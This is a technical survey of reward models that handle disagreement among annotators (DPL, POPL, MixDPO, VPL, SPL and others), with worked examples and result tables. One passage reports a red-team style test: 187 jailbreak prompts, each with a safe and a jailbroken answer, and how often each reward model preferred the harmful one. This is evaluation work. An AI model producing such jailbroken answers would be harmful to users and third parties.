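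More labels would give a more precise estimate of output 0.9's win rate, but they would not narrow those distributions, because people would still be split. Statisticians call the uncertainty that more data removes epistemic and the variation that remains aleatoric. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend DPL's spread to measure only the variation caused by hidden context, which is aleatoric here.

To summarize the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they use a version of the r² familiar from regression:

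r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average of σ²(a)),

taken over outputs drawn uniformly at random. It is the share of the variation in utility that the outputs themselves explain, and the remaining 1 − r² is attributed to hidden context. For the true utilities in the synthetic test, the means have a variance of 0.083 and the average variance within an output is 0.163, so r² is 0.34. Hidden context affects only a fifth of the outputs but accounts for two thirds of the variance.

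### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real text using HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. At first, the reward models could predict the annotator's instruction from the question, because most questions in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta.

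The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. DPL therefore detected the conflict between the instructions without explicit information about it. The categorical version had lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively). Its training slightly rewarded spreading out the probabilities, which may have lowered r². This makes r² better for comparing datasets under one method than for measuring how much hidden context a dataset contains.

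The hidden context in this experiment was a labelling instruction with two values, and it reversed many choices. A mood that shifted only a few percent of the labels would change r² much less, and nobody has shown that DPL would detect it.

### Scoring an answer by its low end

A developer can use the distributions to avoid answers that would be rejected by some people or under some instructions. The developer scores each answer by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean, such as the 1st percentile, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution.

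One test prompt is a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the reward for an answer that lists the tools has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the reward for a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The list has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher by the low quantile, which is −0.66 for the refusal and −1.33 for the list.

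Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with a safe answer and a harmful, or jailbroken, one. For ordinary questions, they also measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
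|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, mean score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, 1% quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, mean score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, 1% quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model preferred 47 jailbroken answers, while risk-averse scoring with categorical DPL preferred 25 and was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. All of the improvement came from scoring by a quantile, since DPL's mean scores favoured the jailbroken answer more often than the standard model did. The experiment tested only how the reward models ranked existing answers, without training a chatbot on the scores.

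Low quantiles also depend on each group's baseline utility, which comparisons can't reveal. Suppose the paragraph about the Pell Grant has a utility of −1 for richer students and +10 for poorer ones, and leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. The worst result is −1 with the paragraph and 0 without it, so a risk-averse developer leaves it out. Now subtract 10 from both utilities for poorer students, because they are worse off to begin with. Every student still makes the same choices, but the worst result is now −1 with the paragraph and −10 without it, so the same developer includes it.

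The labels are identical in the two cases, so no method trained on them alone can identify the cautious option. Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because the subtraction lowers both options' averages by the same amount.

### The independence assumption

An annotator judges both answers in the same context, but DPL's loss treats the answers' scores as independent draws, as if a different person had scored each one.

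To see what can go wrong, let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let u(a) = z and u(b) = z − 0.1. Output a is better by 0.1 in both contexts, so it wins every comparison. Its true distribution is +1 or −1, and b's is +0.9 or −1.1. If the scores are drawn independently, a score of +1 for a beats either score for b, but a score of −1 beats only −1.1. The predicted chance that a wins is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

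The true distributions therefore have a loss of −log 0.75, or 0.29, on every label. Categorical DPL can reduce this loss to zero by putting all of a's probability on one score and all of b's on a lower one. In the mean-and-variance version, the true means and standard deviations would give each label a probability of only 53%, so training would again shrink the standard deviations relative to the gap between the means. Neither version therefore recovers the true spread.

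Now let u(b) be −z − 0.1 instead. The true distribution for output b is still +0.9 or −1.1, but b now wins in one context and loses in the other. The same two distributions are therefore compatible with a win rate of 100% or 50%, depending on whether a and b have high utility in the same context.

The mean-and-variance formula is Thurstone's law with the correlation r set to zero. The fitted distributions will therefore tend to be too narrow when a mood raises or lowers both answers' scores together, and too wide when a context raises one score and lowers the other. The jailbreak test probably benefited from distributions that were too wide, because the helpfulness instruction favours the harmful answer and the harmlessness instruction favours the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL recovers the true distributions.

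A developer who only wants to rank answers may not need DPL to capture a shared mood, since the mood cancels out of the comparison. But the omission matters if the developer uses σ to measure how much users' satisfaction with an answer varies.

Zhang and colleagues restored the correlation during training. They assumed that annotators give similar scores to similar answers, and estimated r for each pair from the share of annotators who called it a tie. They also used the strength of each preference, counting a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

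They then measured how well each model identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original DPL loss scored 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, while the new method scored 0.615 and 0.582. The new method also predicted individual preferences more accurately, at 66% compared with 53% on MultiPref and 68% compared with 57% on HelpSteer2.

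Zhang and colleagues changed the loss and the correlation together, so their results don't show how much the correlation helped. DPL's poor accuracy may be partly due to Zhang and colleagues' training set-up, because mean-and-variance DPL was as accurate as a standard model on HH-RLHF. The model that best detected disagreement on HelpSteer2, with a score of 0.648, learned the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings directly.

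### Whole reward functions instead of separate spreads

DPL can't predict a given person's choice, because its only input is the question and answer. If a fifth of students want the grant paragraph, DPL can represent that proportion, but it makes the same prediction for a student who has chosen the paragraph ten times in a row as for one who has never chosen it.

DPL also doesn't record which preferences go together. Suppose half the people in a canteen want meat and half want vegetarian food. Steak, burgers and lentils each have a utility of 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest, so their true utility distributions are identical. But serving steak on Monday and burgers on Tuesday gives the meat-eaters a total utility of 2 and the vegetarians 0, while serving steak and lentils gives everybody 1.

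Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* to argue for learning a set of complete reward functions, ideally including one for each group. They accept that separate distributions are adequate when a chatbot only has to avoid a single risky answer, but in tasks with several steps, one group can lose every time.

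Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL) starts with many random reward functions and puts the comparisons in random order. It drops every function that gets the first comparison wrong, then every remaining function that gets the second wrong, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate them all. One of the remaining functions goes into the next generation. When two groups' preferences conflict, whichever comparison comes first determines which functions survive, so repeating the process in different orders keeps functions that suit each group. POPL then makes small random changes to the selected functions and starts again.

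On the synthetic data with the break at 0.8, POPL's set contained a good reward function for each value of z. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found the right one from a few comparisons made in that context, so the set could also be used to personalize answers. On the jailbreaks, POPL preferred the harmful answer 17.6% of the time when scores were averaged over the set, and 15.0% when each answer got its 10th-percentile score. Risk-averse categorical DPL preferred it 13.4% of the time, only three fewer pairs of answers than POPL's 15.0%.

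The spread among the reward functions in POPL's set is meant to represent disagreement between groups, but the supporting theorem assumes noiseless labels. With real labels, a careless choice early in the order can eliminate a good function. Random changes can also leave functions that differ only where no comparisons distinguish them, and those differences reflect a lack of data rather than disagreement.

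### Strength of preference

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) puts the distribution on people's sensitivity to quality rather than on the outputs' scores. In this version of DPO, the chance that someone chooses the first answer is the average of σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, Δ is the reward gap, and β, the sensitivity, is a positive random number. If the gap is 1 and β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5, the chance is 62% for the less sensitive people and 97% for the more sensitive ones, or 80% overall.

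This spread represents variation in how strongly people prefer an answer, not ignorance or disagreement about which answer is better. Because β is always positive, everyone favors the same answer. The spread could represent fatigue that halves every gap in utility, but two equally large groups with opposite tastes would produce a gap of zero, just as if everyone were indifferent. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality.

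They tested two distributions for β on small language models. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. On PRISM, Pythia won 51.1% of the time after ordinary DPO, 59.6% with a lognormal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On HH-RLHF, the lognormal version did slightly better than DPO, but the gamma version won 58.2% of the time, compared with 69.3% for DPO. The choice of distribution therefore matters. Win rates from a single AI judge don't measure whether people with different tastes were better served.

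### Disagreement or ignorance?

Several later reward models learn their distributions from ratings. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) fitted a normal distribution to the ratings for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They intend each distribution's variance to capture differences between people and changes within one person due to mood and context. To measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, they trained three such models and checked how much their scores differed.

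The two measures were less separate in practice. When Lou and colleagues used arithmetic as an example of unfamiliar material, the three models diverged more, but the variance within a single model also rose. People are unlikely to disagree more about sums than about prose, so the variance probably also reflected the model's unfamiliarity with arithmetic. The training data were HelpSteer2 ratings. If Lou and colleagues used the combined ratings from the original release, those data did not show when people disagreed about the same answer.

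Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for each of 19 rated qualities. The method builds an overall distribution by taking a weighted average of the qualities' 5th percentiles, then of their 10th percentiles, and so on. This assumes that whoever rates an answer low on one quality rates it low on all of them, which fits poorly for answers that are helpful but harmful. Dorka also describes the spread as aleatoric, but leaves training on annotators' raw, conflicting labels to future work.

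Dorka then trained a chatbot with a risk-averse score and found that the low end of its reward distribution improved while the average stayed about the same. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and these measurements, so the result doesn't show that people found fewer of the answers bad.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, checked their predicted score distributions against multiple human ratings of the same answer. They generated scores with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample step by step, so they didn't have to assume a shape for the distribution. On helpfulness, 37.6% of the distributions had separate clusters when annotators' ratings of the answer were within one point of each other, compared with 63.2% when the answer had received both low and high ratings.

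This is good evidence that the spread contains information about disagreement. But more than a third of the distributions were split even where annotators nearly agreed, so the spread must also contain something else. On ratings of correctness, a single distribution used for every answer was closer to people's distributions than the model's were, by two of three measures. Wang and colleagues checked a version that had also learned from ratings. For their comparison-only version, they had to invent target scores a fixed distance apart.

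Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean score improved the choice of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test, so disagreement added little to the ranking of answers on these benchmarks.

Other researchers explicitly model ignorance. The confidence bounds in *RewardUQ* (2026) measure uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, are concerned with policies that exploit a reward model's errors, and derive a cautious score for an answer with uncertain reward r:

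cautious score = −λ log(average of e^(−r/λ)),

where λ is again the strength of RLHF's penalty. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is 1, but the cautious score is 0.57 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 0.1. A large λ gives nearly the average and a small one nearly the worst case.

The formula works for any distribution of rewards, but the effect of caution depends on where the distribution came from. If the 0 and the 2 are estimates from two models trained on too little data, caution protects against an error that more labels could correct. If they are the utilities of two groups of users, a small λ gives the dissatisfied group something close to a veto, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

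## How do variational reward models infer one person's preferences, and how well do they work?

Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a person's past choices to predict their next ones, which distributional reward models do not do. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring a vector z from a few of one person's comparisons and using it as an extra input when scoring answers. Their method worked well on simulated users but has done less well in later tests.

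### A score that depends on the person

VPL keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but makes each score depend on z as well as on the answer:

P(a over b, given z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)),

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose z is a single number and the long explanation of the leaking tap scores 3z more than the four-line fix. Someone with z = 1 then picks the explanation 95% of the time, and someone with z = −1 picks it 5% of the time. In the language experiments z had 512 or 1,024 numbers, and none of them had a meaning fixed in advance. (This z is something the model infers, whereas the z in u(a, z) stood for everything that affects a comparison.)

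Nobody tells the model what z is, so the probability of a person's labels is an average over all the values z could have:

p(labels) = ∫ p(labels | z) p(z) dz.

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before the model has any labels from the person. It is usually a bell curve centred on zero for each number in the vector. The integral has no exact solution when a neural network calculates the scores. Approximating it on a grid is impractical because trying ten values for each of 512 numbers would take 10⁵¹² evaluations.

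VPL avoids computing the integral by training a second network, the encoder, to estimate which values of z fit a person's labels. The encoder takes a set of that person's comparisons and returns a normal distribution over z, with a mean and a variance for each number in z. In the language version, a pretrained model turns each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the content. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the results from all the comparisons. The reward model then scores a new answer from its embedding and a z drawn from the encoder's distribution.

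After a new user answers two to eight questions, the encoder infers a value of the latent variable z for them, with no further training. The developer has to know which labels came from the same person, but not who that person is.

### The evidence lower bound

The two networks train together to maximize

(average of log p(labels | z) over the encoder's z) − β × KL(encoder's distribution, prior).

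When β is 1, this quantity never exceeds the logarithm of p(labels). Statisticians call p(labels) the evidence, so they call this quantity the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The part before the minus sign is the usual Bradley-Terry training objective, except that the model also uses z to predict the choices. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. If z is a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero if the encoder returns the prior for everyone, and it grows as the distribution becomes more specific to one person. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a handful of labels. It also keeps everyone's z in the same region, so the developer can draw realistic values from the prior when training a policy.

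In the tap example, suppose half the population are plumbers who want the short fix and half are householders who want the explanation. A model without z predicts 50% for everyone and has a loss of 0.69 per label. Now suppose the encoder gives a plumber's z a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The prediction loss falls to about 0.12 per label, but the KL divergence adds 0.82 when β = 1. With one label to predict, the total loss is 0.94 with z and 0.69 without it, so the model does better without z. With eight labels, the total loss is about 1.8 with z and 5.5 without it.

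Developers can also make β smaller. Poddar and colleagues used 0.0001 for their simplest language dataset and zero for the others. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, so training no longer keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior.

### Putting everyone's rewards on one scale

Comparisons provide little information about the scale of a person's rewards, especially if the person never contradicts themselves. A score gap of 5 gives the observed choice a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 50 gives it practically 100%, so the loss hardly distinguishes them. VPL can therefore learn rewards between 0 and 5 for one person's z and between 0 and 500 for another's. A policy trained on both will mostly learn to please the second person.

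Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward for each output a with a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. It is the predicted chance, given z, that a is preferred to another output, averaged over a sample of them. In a simulated maze, this worked better than the raw rewards or two other ways of rescaling them.

The new reward is the Borda count again, calculated separately for each z, so it treats everyone's preferences as equally intense.

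### Choosing the questions

Some questions are more informative than others. If everyone prefers birds to rabbits, the developer learns nothing by asking users to choose between them, while a single question about cats and dogs may separate two groups.

VPL can search for informative questions automatically. Poddar and colleagues drew many random sets of questions, ran the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (256 patterns for eight questions), and kept the set whose answers would reveal the most about z. The search happens once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions. In simulated control tasks, policies did as well with these questions as with twice as many random ones. But the calculation assumes that all patterns of answers are equally likely, so it could overrate a question that almost everyone answers the same way.

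### Results on simulated users

In the robotics experiments, simulated users disagreed about where in a maze the robot should go or where in a house it should put a bowl. The standard reward model averaged the conflicting goals or favored the majority's goal, and DPL correctly assigned a wide spread of rewards but couldn't identify which user had which goal. Policies trained with VPL reached the right goal far more often, and in the maze they did about as well as a policy given each user's goal. VPL also kept its advantage in a version of the bowl task with 100 users, each with their own ranking of five locations.

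For the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues built a small dataset called Pets, in which two groups agree that birds are best and rabbits worst but disagree about cats and dogs. They also adapted UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and always picks the answer that scores higher on it.

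| Reward model, based on GPT-2 | Pets, cats against dogs | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.27% | 49.84% | 53.48% |
| Mean-and-variance or categorical DPL | 70.62% | 49.57% | 52.92% |
| VPL | 100% | 74.75% | 61.49% |

With the larger Llama 2 and two user types, VPL scored 76.41% and Bradley-Terry 47.17%, in a single run.

The Bradley-Terry model scores about 50% with two user types because Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the helpfulness user and the honesty user disagreed. Any model that makes the same prediction for both users is right about one and wrong about the other. Choosing pairs this way is a reasonable test of whether VPL can tell the users apart, but it exaggerates the practical benefit. Only about 4,000 of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs were kept, so a gain of 25 percentage points on them would add about 1.6 points over the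 whole dataset.

VPL seems to have identified the two types almost perfectly. It scored 76.41%, close to the 77.04% that a standard model scored when Poddar and colleagues trained it on the honesty user alone, although on a different selection of pairs. With four types, VPL scored much lower, at 61.49%, perhaps because the questions gave less information. With two types, the users disagreed on every question, so one answer was enough to identify the user. With four, Poddar and colleagues removed only the pairs on which all four agreed, so two types could still give the same answer.

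They also tested VPL with mistakes in the new user's answers. It still beat the other methods when they flipped a quarter of the answers at random, and longer sets of answers made it more robust because the correct answers were more likely to outnumber the flipped ones. If each answer points to the right one of two types 75% of the time, a majority vote over two answers (ties broken at random) is right 75% of the time, and a vote over eight is right 93% of the time. When they flipped half the answers, the answers contained no information and VPL did no better than Bradley-Terry.

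### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can stop using z altogether. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, normally the prior, and the reward model scores answers without using z. The tap example with one label shows how the training objective can favour this outcome. Kim and Kim add that real text makes collapse more likely, because someone's choices between long answers are hard to compress into a useful z, and the reward model can do fairly well from the question and answer alone. If z isn't useful early in training, even a tiny KL penalty will gradually pull the encoder's distribution to the prior.

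They detected collapse by counting active units. A unit is one of the numbers in z, and it counts as active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.005 across the test data. Zero active units means complete collapse.

However, z can have many active units without being useful. A unit counts as active even if its mean varies with a standard deviation of just over 0.07, compared with 1 for the prior. The variation might also reflect which questions people answered rather than which answers they chose. In Kim and Kim's tests with two user types, up to 91% of VPL's units were active, but VPL still did no better than Bradley-Terry.

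Their remedy starts from an imaginary mirrored annotator, who makes the opposite choice to a real annotator in every comparison. They gave both annotators' choices to VPL encoders trained on Pets. A collapsed encoder returned the same distribution for both. A successful encoder gave the mirrored annotator a mean close to the negative of the real annotator's, with the same variance.

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to behave like the successful one. It adds the loss

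½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where μ and μ′ are the means for the real and mirrored annotators, ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of their variances, and η is a small weight, normally 0.1. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The loss is therefore zero when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way. If the encoder ignores the choices and returns the same nonzero mean for both, the first half of the loss is 1.

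SPL also passes z through a series of transformations that can turn its normal distribution into a more complicated one. To guide these transformations, SPL splits some of the encoder's output into a part that changes sign for the mirrored annotator and a part that stays the same. The first part shifts z and the second stretches it. Finally, SPL uses z to rescale the answer's embedding instead of just adding z to the reward model's input.

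| Reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Pets | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| DPL | 61.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

Kim and Kim tried three KL weights on both this model and a smaller one. With four types, VPL collapsed in every case and scored about 57%, while SPL never collapsed and scored about 62%. With two types, the improvement was only about one percentage point. SPL also needed a fair number of labels. When each person supplied two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, SPL's advantage over Bradley-Terry on the smaller model with four types fell to 1.2 points.

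On the larger model, the transformations of z contributed more to the improvement than the new loss did, although they also use the mirrored annotator. Adding only the loss to VPL left the encoder collapsed and accuracy at 57.2%, and removing it from the full method lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.1%. The loss mattered more on the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

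### Why the two sets of results differ

VPL scored 74.75% with two user types in the original paper and about 62% in Kim and Kim's, on datasets with the same name. Bradley-Terry's score was higher in Kim and Kim's paper, at 62% rather than 50%. The most likely explanation is that the datasets contained different pairs.

Poddar and colleagues kept about 4,000 pairs per user for two types and 7,500 for four. Kim and Kim don't mention a filter, and they had 27,818 training samples per type in both cases. A filter based on disagreement should have left different numbers. Their test set also can't consist only of disputed pairs, because their Bradley-Terry model scored 62% overall. If each pair appears once for each of the two types, a model without z gets exactly half of the disputed labels right, so at least about a quarter of the pairs must be undisputed for it to reach that score.

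Pairs that both types of user rank the same way raise the score of a model that treats everyone alike. They also make the latent variable z harder to learn, because the answers don't help the encoder distinguish the types and z improves fewer predictions.

Poddar and colleagues also set the KL weight to zero for these datasets, whereas the lowest value Kim and Kim tested was 0.0000003. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the encoder back to the prior while it is still learning to use z. The base models differed as well. Because of these differences, the 75% and 62% figures can't be compared directly, and VPL's collapse with four types doesn't contradict its original eight-point lead over Bradley-Terry. The collapse does show that VPL is fragile, since a developer's real data will include many pairs on which people agree.

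### When labels stay on people's devices

Collapse is a bigger risk when each person's labels have to be encoded separately, because the KL penalty can outweigh the gain in accuracy when there are few labels per person, as in the one-label example. This is the situation in federated learning, where the data stay on each user's device, or client, and the developer's server receives only updates to the model. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated it with HH-RLHF in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, giving half the clients only helpfulness comparisons and the other half only harmlessness comparisons.

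The new method replaced the fixed prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions, so that a client with little data could borrow from similar ones. It also grouped the clients into two clusters and pulled each client's z towards its cluster's prototype. GPT-4o then compared the trained chatbot's answers with those of an untrained baseline. With 100 clients and the small model Gemma-2B, plain federated VPL won 53% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness, while the new method won 60% and 92%. The new method also worked better for clients who had taken no part in training. In a separate test with 20 clients, plain VPL's win rate on helpfulness fell from 56% for clients seen in training to 49% for new ones, while the new method's fell from 65% to 63%.

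Koo and colleagues describe plain federated VPL as collapsed, but it did clearly better than the methods without personalization, so its z must have contained something useful. It is also unclear what z represents in their system. In the published formula, z adjusts the scores for "first answer" and "second answer" by amounts that don't depend on the answers' content, so a constant z for a client could only favour one position. During training, however, the encoder computes z from a labelled pair, and the model then uses z to predict that same pair's label. The two prototypes also match the two groups the researchers created, whereas a developer with real users wouldn't know how many groups to expect.

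### Learning without annotator identities

VPL can't train on a dataset that doesn't record which labels came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this requirement for robots and other control tasks in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), turns each recorded sequence of movements into an embedding and subtracts the rejected sequence's embedding from the chosen one's. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction and its opposite represent two possible tastes, such as driving faster and driving slower.

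A new user answers some questions, and P3L weights each direction in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the user's choices. If a direction gives every choice a probability of 95%, its opposite gives every choice 5%, so the combined reward points strongly along the first. If the user has no preference along a direction, it and its opposite get similar weights and cancel out.

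In simulated tasks, P3L without user identities predicted new users' choices better than VPL with them. P3L scored 93.5% against VPL's 52.0% when users wanted a robot arm to reach different targets, and 72.2% against 51.7% in a kitchen with four possible jobs. But accurate predictions didn't always produce good behaviour. In the kitchen, policies trained on P3L's rewards completed the user's preferred job only 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% for VPL. When P3L was given information about which labels came from the same user, it scored 78.4% on predictions, and its policies completed the preferred job 66.1% of the time.

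P3L doesn't overcome the limits on what anonymous comparisons can reveal. Reversing a label only changes the sign of a difference, which can affect PCA's directions only by changing the average difference. If users' preferences roughly cancel out, PCA mostly finds how the recorded movements differ from one another, regardless of what people thought of them. The information about taste comes from the new user, who had to answer 15 to 250 questions, depending on the task.

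Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in VPL, but they use the term for a breakdown in training in which the encoder returned invalid numbers. In Kim and Kim's experiments, training ran normally but produced a useless z. Kalra and colleagues also say that VPL needs a fixed number of answers. That is true of the version they tested, but the attention layer in the original language version can handle sets of different sizes.

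### Weighted sums and fixed lists of types

P3L is one of several methods that give each person a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions:

r(a, person) = w₁r₁(a) + w₂r₂(a) + … + wₖrₖ(a).

Researchers call such models low-rank. If k is 3, the developer estimates only three numbers for a new user and can fit them directly to that user's answers. These models have no encoder or prior, so posterior collapse can't occur in the same way. But they can represent only tastes that are mixtures of the shared functions. Decomposed Reward Models, on which Kalra and colleagues based P3L, obtain the shared functions by applying PCA to a language model's embeddings.

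Other methods use a discrete z, which picks one entry from a fixed list of types or codes. One example is the algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues used to sort simulated users into personalities. A discrete z suits a population split into camps, like the meat-eaters and vegetarians in the canteen. It is less suitable when people differ by degrees, as they might in how much detail they like.

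### Simulated users have no moods

In all of the experiments above, each simulated user follows one fixed rule. The honesty user always picks the answer with the higher honesty score, and the person who wants the kettle moved always wants that. The labels the encoder uses to infer z therefore follow the same rule as the labels the model has to predict, so a z that captures the rule never becomes outdated.

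Real annotators' choices reflect both lasting traits and temporary states such as mood, but the benchmarks' simulated users have no such states. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether z would track a real person's mood, average it out or treat it as a lasting taste, even if a model scored 100% on Pets.

Flipping some of the labels at random doesn't solve this problem. Independent flips resemble slips of attention, which largely cancel out over eight comparisons. But an annotator in a hurry might lean towards the shorter response in all eight, and more comparisons from the same session would only make the encoder more confident. In the extreme case, the mirrored annotator, every choice is reversed. SPL trains the encoder to infer a person with the opposite tastes, which would be a mistake if the annotator had merely had a bad day.

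### Tests on real people

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested VPL on choices by real people. The choices came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two unnamed chatbots, and 723 participants from PRISM, all of whom had made at least five comparisons. To focus on matters of taste, they kept questions that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalization and pairs of replies on which five AI judges disagreed.

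| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with written personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The columns give the size of the Llama 3 model in billions of parameters. PAL represents each user as a mixture of typical sets of preferences. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±6 points for Chatbot Arena and ±2 points for PRISM. VPL was therefore better than guessing on PRISM, but may not have been on Chatbot Arena with the 8B model.

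The standard model beat VPL by 3 to 13 points, but it had more data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, because it doesn't need several labels from each person. The training split of their filtered benchmark contained only 23 Chatbot Arena users and 280 PRISM users, and an encoder can't learn much about how people's tastes vary from 23 people. The comparison therefore shows that a developer with a large pool of labels, mostly from people who gave only one, may get better predictions by ignoring who gave each label, but it doesn't show that z is useless.

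SynthesizeMe replaces the latent vector with a written description. A language model guesses why a user preferred each answer, and the method keeps the guesses that best help predict some of the user's other choices. The model then writes a short persona from these guesses, and the method adds a few informative past choices. When Llama 3.3 70B acted as the judge, personas and selected past choices raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%, but the past choices alone did just as well. Adding personas to a trained Bradley-Terry model made no clear difference.

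One advantage of a persona is that the person it describes can read it and object. PRISM participants had stated at the start what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues could check the personas against those statements. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they found that 56% of the personas written by the 70B model matched their own user's statement, compared with about 47% for a randomly chosen user's. So the personas contain some information about the people they describe, but not much.

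Half of the Chatbot Arena users had made seven comparisons or fewer, which makes it hard to infer a person's preferences from one day's labels and test the inference on labels from another day. Ryan and colleagues call for a large dataset in which the same people give feedback repeatedly over time, and note that academic researchers don't yet have one.

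## What do these models assume about whether the hidden variable stays fixed?

Someone may choose long answers today and short ones tomorrow, when they are in a hurry. How a reward model handles this depends on whether it assumes the hidden variable z can change between comparisons.

| Model | Assumption about z | Use of a person's earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | There is no z. One set of scores applies to everyone at all times, and disagreement is noise. | None |
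| DPL | z is in effect a fresh draw for every comparison, from a distribution that never changes. | None |
| VPL | Each person has one z, which applies to all their labels and stays the same after deployment. | Old and new choices count equally |

DPL assumes the hidden variable is drawn anew for each comparison and VPL assumes it stays fixed for each user, so neither fits a mood that lasts for an afternoon.

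Some newer methods still assume, as VPL does, that the hidden variable stays fixed. The federated version of VPL by Koo and colleagues gives each user a single vector. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adapts to a handful of example comparisons and assumes they all reflect one criterion.

### A user who is sometimes in a hurry

Suppose a user prefers long answers when they have time and short ones when they're in a hurry, and the preferred answer scores 2 points higher in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user chooses the answer they prefer at that moment 88% of the time. Over several days, the user compares eight pairs, choosing the long answer five times and the short one three times.

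Suppose a model with a fixed z allows for only two kinds of user, those who always prefer long answers and those who always prefer short ones, and starts with even odds. Each "long" label multiplies the odds that the user prefers long answers by 0.88/0.12, or e², and each "short" label divides them by e². Three of the "long" labels cancel the three "short" ones, and the remaining two give odds of e⁴, about 55 to 1. The model now assigns a 98% probability to the user preferring long answers, although the user prefers them only when they have time.

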